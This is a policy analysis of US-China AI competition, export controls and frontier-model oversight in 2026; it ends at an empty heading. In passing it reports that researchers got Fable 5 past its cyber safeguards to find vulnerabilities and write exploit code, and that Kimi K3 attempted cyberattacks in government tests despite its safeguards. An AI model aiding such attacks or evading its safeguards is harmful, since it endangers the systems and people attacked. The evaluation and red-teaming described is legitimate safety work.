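Progress in both countries' best AI models did not slow between 2024 and the summer of 2026, so there is no general slowdown for tacit coordination or anything else to explain. This doesn't rule out restraint, because outsiders can measure only the models that companies let them use, and companies may be withholding better ones.

### The pace of the best models

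Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI model together, so it can compare models that did not take the same tests. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

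The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026.

All of those record-setting models are American. The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 157.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. That is about 12 points a year, compared with 13 for the best American score over nearly the same period. More than half of the Chinese gain came after January 2026.

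A short pause could easily go unnoticed in the index, because companies release models irregularly. The best score rose by only 0.3 points in the three months after GPT-5, then jumped by nearly 3 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could hold back a finished model for two months without visibly changing the trend.

### Computing power and money

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company performs to train a model. Epoch AI has estimated it for some of the models released up to December 2025:

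| Model | Country | Training compute (operations) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 138.5 |

On these estimates, Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only two points more. Compute is a poor guide to how good a particular model will be, but a better guide to how many large training runs a country could carry out. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

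The United States also has far more private money for AI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counts 50 notable American models to China's 30. Private investment is a less complete measure for China, where the state pays for more of the industry, but American companies also lead in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

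### How far behind China is

Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, have estimated China's lag in months. So has the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a narrower estimate.

| Source | Models compared | Skills tested | Lag |
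|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the best US models | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the best closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

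The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

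Kimi K3 led some people to conclude that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking. But 58% of that index's weight goes to AI agents and short coding problems, as scaling01 points out, and the 35 tests that Moonshot published included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics.

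K3 did much worse on cyberattacks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached, on average, step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded about 20 times. The two institutes called the results preliminary because they ran only a few tests.

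Even the general estimate is imprecise, since the 90% range for K3's ECI score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of about three to eight months. A government would therefore probably miss a five-month change in the gap.

Some widely quoted figures give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. The Stanford index put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3%. These percentages are differences between test scores, which shrink when both countries' models approach full marks. They don't measure how long a follower would need to catch up.

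Another limitation of the table is that its months measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A government considering a pause would want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14.

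### Closed and open models

Many comparisons of "Chinese" and "American" models actually compare open and closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights and most leading American companies don't, so the gap between the countries overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. There are exceptions in both countries, though. Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps Qwen3-Max closed, and the American company OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

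Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because 8 points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The UK AISI estimate also compares open models with closed ones. A year earlier that gap was 6 to 10 months.

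The newest figures conflict on whether China is catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, warned that China's lag could grow to nine months. On the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this problem by using one fixed version of an index from the same company. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that, on his measure, K3.1 Pro matched an American model only 64 days older. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, but only because no better open model had come out.

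### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules. BIS revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision covered more technologies and changed the performance thresholds above which a chip needs a licence, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

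In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened export limits on chipmaking equipment. BIS also added many Chinese companies to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. A month later, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls again and introduced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the US government never enforced the framework.

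The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2025 it decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The rule implementing this decision, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, capped a chip's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and Chinese buyers had to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

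Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to limit this access. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

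Rough arithmetic shows what the threshold allows. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 750 chips would take more than five months to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. The threshold therefore leaves room for a small company but not for a frontier developer.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report what they ship. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

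These controls are coercion of one state by another. They are legally regulation because they bind American exporters, but they don't slow American AI development, and the H200 conditions even protect American developers' chip supply. The controls aren't tacit coordination either, because China has not chosen to go without the chips. If the United States surged ahead, China would want to speed up but would find it harder to do so, so a slower pace would reflect inability rather than restraint.

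Under a declared trade truce, the two governments are holding back from some trade measures against each other. For example, China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. This restraint covers chips and minerals, not the pace of either country's AI programme.

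### Why China lags

A shortage of chips is the best-supported explanation. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so even a sixteenfold disadvantage in compute may mean a lag of only months. The November rule might have provided a test of this explanation. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu postponed its releases soon afterwards because it had less access to advanced chips. But the report covers only one company, and it appeared while data centres still had most of their 90 days left.

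Lack of money probably adds to the problem, although money alone would not buy chips that American law keeps out of China. Money is short partly because companies give their models away, a strategy that makes it harder to earn the revenue to pay for the next training run.

Bloomberg Intelligence describes a different strategy, in which Chinese companies accept slightly weaker models in return for lower computing costs. It's hard to know how freely they made that choice, because a company with too few chips has to be efficient. If Washington lifted its chip export controls and Chinese companies still bought little computing power, strategy would look like a better explanation than the chip shortage.

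Regulation looks like a weaker explanation for the lag. Zhipu's reported delay was caused by a lack of chips, not by a regulator. scaling01 suspects that American companies spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones. If so, the gap between the two countries' unreleased models would be larger than the gap in the published figures.

China also shows little sign of holding back by choice. Moonshot published K3's weights even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. Beijing has also objected to measures that could keep it from catching up.

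### Distillation

American officials say that Chinese companies owe part of their progress to distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger American models. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The agencies also said there was likely "Chinese government awareness", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China called the accusation "groundless".

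Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation has improved their models. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have also invented methods that American developers now use.

### Would a slower America slow China too?

Besides distillation, Chinese researchers can follow American companies by reading American papers, hiring from the same pool of talent and avoiding approaches that those companies have found not to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

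If that is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to learn from. How much they would slow depends on how much of their progress comes from following American companies. In an invented example, both countries improve by 14 ECI points a year, China is 5 points behind, and the United States then halves its pace to 7. If half of China's progress comes from following, China slows to 10.5 points a year and catches up in about 17 months. If 90% comes from following, China slows to 7.7 points a year and needs about seven years.

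The share of Chinese AI progress that depends on copying American models is unknown, and Gan assumed a figure for it when modelling a monitored pause. In *America First*, mtslive argues that American companies might be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty, but calls the idea speculation and asks for someone to measure how far Chinese models depend on American ones. The share could also change, because Chinese companies that could no longer copy might put more effort into their own research.

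ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on computing power or research methods from longer delays before a model's release. Delays would not slow American research, but they would leave Chinese companies with older models to learn from. Limits on research would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it.

Observers could mistake a Chinese slowdown of this kind for tacit coordination. If American models improved more slowly and Chinese models then did too, it would look as if Beijing had slowed down in return, even though Chinese companies might be going as fast as they could.

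How long Americans will tolerate slower progress also depends on what they believe about the gap with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. This condition depends on how far behind China is, so it could justify a pause even if he expected China to keep racing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

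### What each government can see

American officials can examine most leading Chinese models closely because the weights are public. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it chose and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check its set-up. Outsiders can use closed American models only through interfaces the developers control. Less is also known about how those models were trained. Epoch AI is confident of its training compute estimates for several DeepSeek models, but has none for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

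Neither government can rely on public information about models still in development. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Until then, Beijing would have needed spies or a leak to know how capable the model was.

The US government has trouble tracking even chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. In one smuggling case, the accused allegedly used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China. If he is right, even the most advanced chips were getting past the export controls.

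Rented computing power is even harder to monitor, because satellite images of China can't show a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia. The November rule makes data centres and chip exporters check who ultimately owns their customers, and Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Those records would help show who has the chips, but not which models are being trained on them.

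## Oversight and competition in the United States

American law allows companies to train frontier models, and no statute requires a licence to release them. State laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal review before release is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from every customer for almost three weeks.

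### What developers have to do

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to share safety test results before releasing models above a certain capability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

The main federal measure since then is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which models count as "covered", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order includes a statement that it creates no licensing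 or preclearance requirement, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026).

Because the test is classified, China may not know which American models the order covers. Schelling thought a tacit limit had to be conspicuous to both sides, so a secret threshold is poorly suited to be one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would put it below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

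The European Union's AI Act (2024) also binds American companies, because it applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level, even if training is still under way.

| Rule | Start | Before release | Afterwards | Enforcement |
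|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | Voluntary sharing of software weaknesses | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
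| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

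The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is stronger than either state's, but it covers only the European market, so a company could keep training the model at home and sell it elsewhere.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Department of Justice has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. By mid-September some House Democrats wanted to delay the congressional recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress was at a standstill.

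### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software.

Three days later, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes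 the directive as the first known American use of export control powers on a particular frontier model.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and those models found the same vulnerabilities. If those tests were sound, the directive denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

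Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 19 days. According to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is awkward because an executive order disclaims any need for approval.

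Security may not have been the only motive for the order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its planned release. The Decoder considers the dispute with the Pentagon a likely factor in the order.

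OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick then warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction, because Anthropic had just lost its best product.

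These two cases show that American oversight has delayed models. The delays came from an emergency use of export law and from informal pressure, rather than from rules that set requirements for developers in advance.

### Control of access and control of development

The June directive controlled who could use two finished models, but it did not require Anthropic to stop training others. The request to OpenAI concerned only the launch. Both companies could keep improving their models while customers waited.

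Suspending a model or adding safeguards can also slow the development of new models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its best models, which may have slowed their research. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. A long suspension would also cut the revenue that pays for the next training run, although the 19-day suspension probably had little effect on it.

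Delaying access deprives Chinese companies of a newer model to distil, but it may also win them customers. Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

The episode meets the first test for tacit coordination, unused capacity, because Anthropic had a finished model that it was not selling. It fails the second because Anthropic was holding the model back under a legal order, and nothing in the public record links the start or end of the suspension to Chinese restraint.

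Anthropic wants Congress to replace this kind of intervention with a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process that applies equally to all frontier developers. In the meantime, it has promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them. Fortune (2026) interprets these promises as an attempt to avoid another delay.

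### How competition with China shapes the rules

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony a few hours before. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026).

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, the signed order allows up to 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for the postponement, but companies also had commercial reasons to want a shorter review. The public record does not show which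 mattered more.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by linking American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from the administration and both parties in Congress. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by describing a race for global dominance. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China by out-innovating it instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned against falling behind.

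These statements present Chinese progress as a reason for the US government to regulate less. American policy therefore responds to China, but tacit restraint would also require the United States to slow down when China does.

### Lobbying with the China argument

Technology companies have made the same case for years. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through several later campaigns:

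- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead.
- In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.
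- Meta funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warned of an AI race with China.
- OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain the upper hand.

In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

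This shows that companies find the argument useful, but the argument could still be true, and some of the people who use it surely believe it. Not all of them want less government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, cites the danger from China when he calls for tighter export controls. Transformer also has interests to disclose. Its main funder has supported organisations that shaped the Biden administration's AI policy, and the article's author and editor helped write a paper it draws on.

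The lobbying has had mixed results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later California passed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead of tests. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed even though its supporters said it was vital to beating China.

### The three premises of deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether removing safety rules would improve it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and rejects all three premises behind that belief.

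Abiri rejects the claim that a faster country gains a lasting lead, arguing that AI spreads too quickly. He cites a gap between American and Chinese models' test scores that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but such percentage gaps exaggerate how much of a lead has gone. Arbel and Tokson's example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is better evidence. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later.

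Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that people learn by doing, whereas much of what makes a good AI model can spread through a paper or an engineer who changes jobs. A lead in the computing power behind frontier AI looks more likely to last, and China's shortage of chips is the best-supported explanation for its lag. A particular method may therefore spread within months while the leader stays months ahead.

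Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow innovation substantially. He argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty about liability, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness.

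The comparison with cars is limited because emission standards created demand for a product that companies could invent and sell. Making a developer wait 30 days creates no comparable demand, although requiring better safeguards might. The June suspension still supports part of Abiri's case, since the companies complained mainly about a process they could not predict, and a clear statute would have been easier to plan for.

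Abiri argues that when a country races without rules, the dangers its own companies create might outweigh its advantage over its rival in each of three periods. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Next, models could guide small groups through making biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. Eventually, competing countries could deploy AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it.

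This is the most important premise, because a short lead might be worth some sacrifice if it made the country safer. It is also the hardest to settle. American rules would reduce the risks from American models, but a terrorist could use an unregulated Chinese one. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for dangers that arise inside American laboratories, such as losing control of a new system or failing to prevent its theft.

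Abiri's argument implies that, if all three premises are false, the United States would be better off with safety rules whatever China did. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Safe Harmony. It differs from the trap that Abiri's title suggests, in which each country deregulates because the other does.

### What a rule could cost

People who fear for the American lead can make the serious reply that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, even a few months could decide who controls the most powerful systems. Arbel and Tokson also think the lead is worth having, but they doubt that rapid self-improvement would give one country a lasting advantage, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns and the follower would soon start improving its own systems in the same way. But this is a forecast, and a government might not want to rely on it for its security.

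How much a rule would reduce the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in July 2026 the best Chinese model was about 5 points behind. If every American model came out 30 days late, the public lead would be about 1.2 points smaller, but it would not keep shrinking. The 90 days in the May draft would have reduced it by about 3.5 points. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would reduce the lead by 1.4 points in the first year, about as much as the 30-day delay, but by 4.2 points, or most of the lead, after three years.

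These figures assume that Chinese companies would keep up their pace, but the companies would probably slow down somewhat with less American work to follow, so the real loss would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out the safety gained. Even so, it suggests that a short review before release would reduce the leading country's lead only slightly, while a lasting limit on research could eliminate it within a few years.

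### A race between American companies?

On most measures of capability, an American frontier developer's closest rival is another American company. American companies built all the recent record-setting models in Epoch AI's index. Chinese developers invest a fraction of what American ones do, according to Transformer. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead.

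In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public, so both had to attract investors as well as customers. The loss of Fable 5 for 19 days probably helped OpenAI more directly than any Chinese company, at least until OpenAI had to limit its own launch.

If the race is mainly domestic, regulation has an advantage over voluntary restraint. A company that slows down alone falls behind its American competitors, but a federal rule slows them all. China matters only if it is close enough to overtake them. This would explain why a developer might want binding rules for everyone while refusing to pause alone.

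The domestic explanation can be overstated. Chinese companies compete for American companies' customers with cheap open models, and several of their chief executives have said they want to build AGI. China also matters politically, even when it isn't the closest competitor, because American companies cite it when they argue against rules that would apply to all of them.

### Trump's position in autumn 2026

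By 14 September, Trump had rejected calls for guardrails on AI, writing that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported that month. After his summit with Xi later in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

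That same day, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement. The agreement is explicit, but it is between the government and American companies, and it does not limit what they may train.

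The administration is also wary of rules made elsewhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. His position would still allow international rules if the United States wrote them.

None of these statements offers American restraint in return for China's. In May, Trump treated regulation as a possible threat to the lead over China, which implies that he would be even less willing to regulate if China caught up. He has not said what he would do if China slowed down, so his position fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, as do the chief executives' answers at the World Economic Forum.

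Later federal action has not filled the gap. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but an investigation does not limit training. The administration also drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body for companies that build state-of-the-art models, but the draft stalled after circulating internally for some weeks, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The export rule of November 2026 is binding, but it restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, not what American developers can train.

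## Oversight and competition in China

A Chinese company usually has to complete a government filing before offering a chatbot to the public, which American federal law does not require. But the main binding rules, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023, apply only to services for the public, so they do not stop a company from training the most powerful model it can build and using it internally.

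### What a developer has to do

The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *外资企业大模型落地中国*, advises companies to check first whether the Interim Measures apply. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A model that only ranks search results in the background falls outside them. A company that adds a chat or translation feature to existing software, however, may bring that feature under the rules.

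If the rules do apply, the developer has to take roughly these steps:

1. During development, it follows rules on handling training data and on annotation, the work of marking up examples for a model to learn from.
2. Before launch, it assesses the security of the service if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.
3. It files such a service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company whose product only calls a model that already has a filing can go through a simpler registration instead.
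4. Once the service is running, it displays the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product page.
5. From then on, it is legally responsible for what the service generates, as a producer of online content. It also has to label AI-generated content, protect users and handle their personal data lawfully.

Article 20 of the Interim Measures also requires the regulator to act against foreign services that reach the Chinese public without meeting the rules. Foreign providers find these requirements hard to meet, so Chinese developers face less American competition for consumers in China.

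Some of the duties also cover training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, although the rules apply only to providers that serve the public.

| Duty | When it applies | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling and annotation | During development | Yes |
| Inspection by regulators | When they ask | Yes, they can examine data and algorithms |
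| Security assessment and filing | Before launch | Partly |
| Content rules, labelling and user protection | After launch | No |

Under the Interim Measures, the regulator can ask a developer how it trained the model behind a public chatbot. The Measures do not cover a similar model that only the developer's own researchers use, although Chinese laws on personal data, data security and trade secrets still apply. If AI begins to speed up AI research, much of that work could be done with such internal models.

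Open models are another gap in the rules. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, and most leading Chinese companies publish theirs. It is also unclear whether sales to business customers are covered, because the Interim Measures do not define "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a company could claim exemption if it served a few chosen business customers who used the AI only internally, but lawyers disagree about whether standardised services open to any business are exempt.

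### Official warnings about self-improving models

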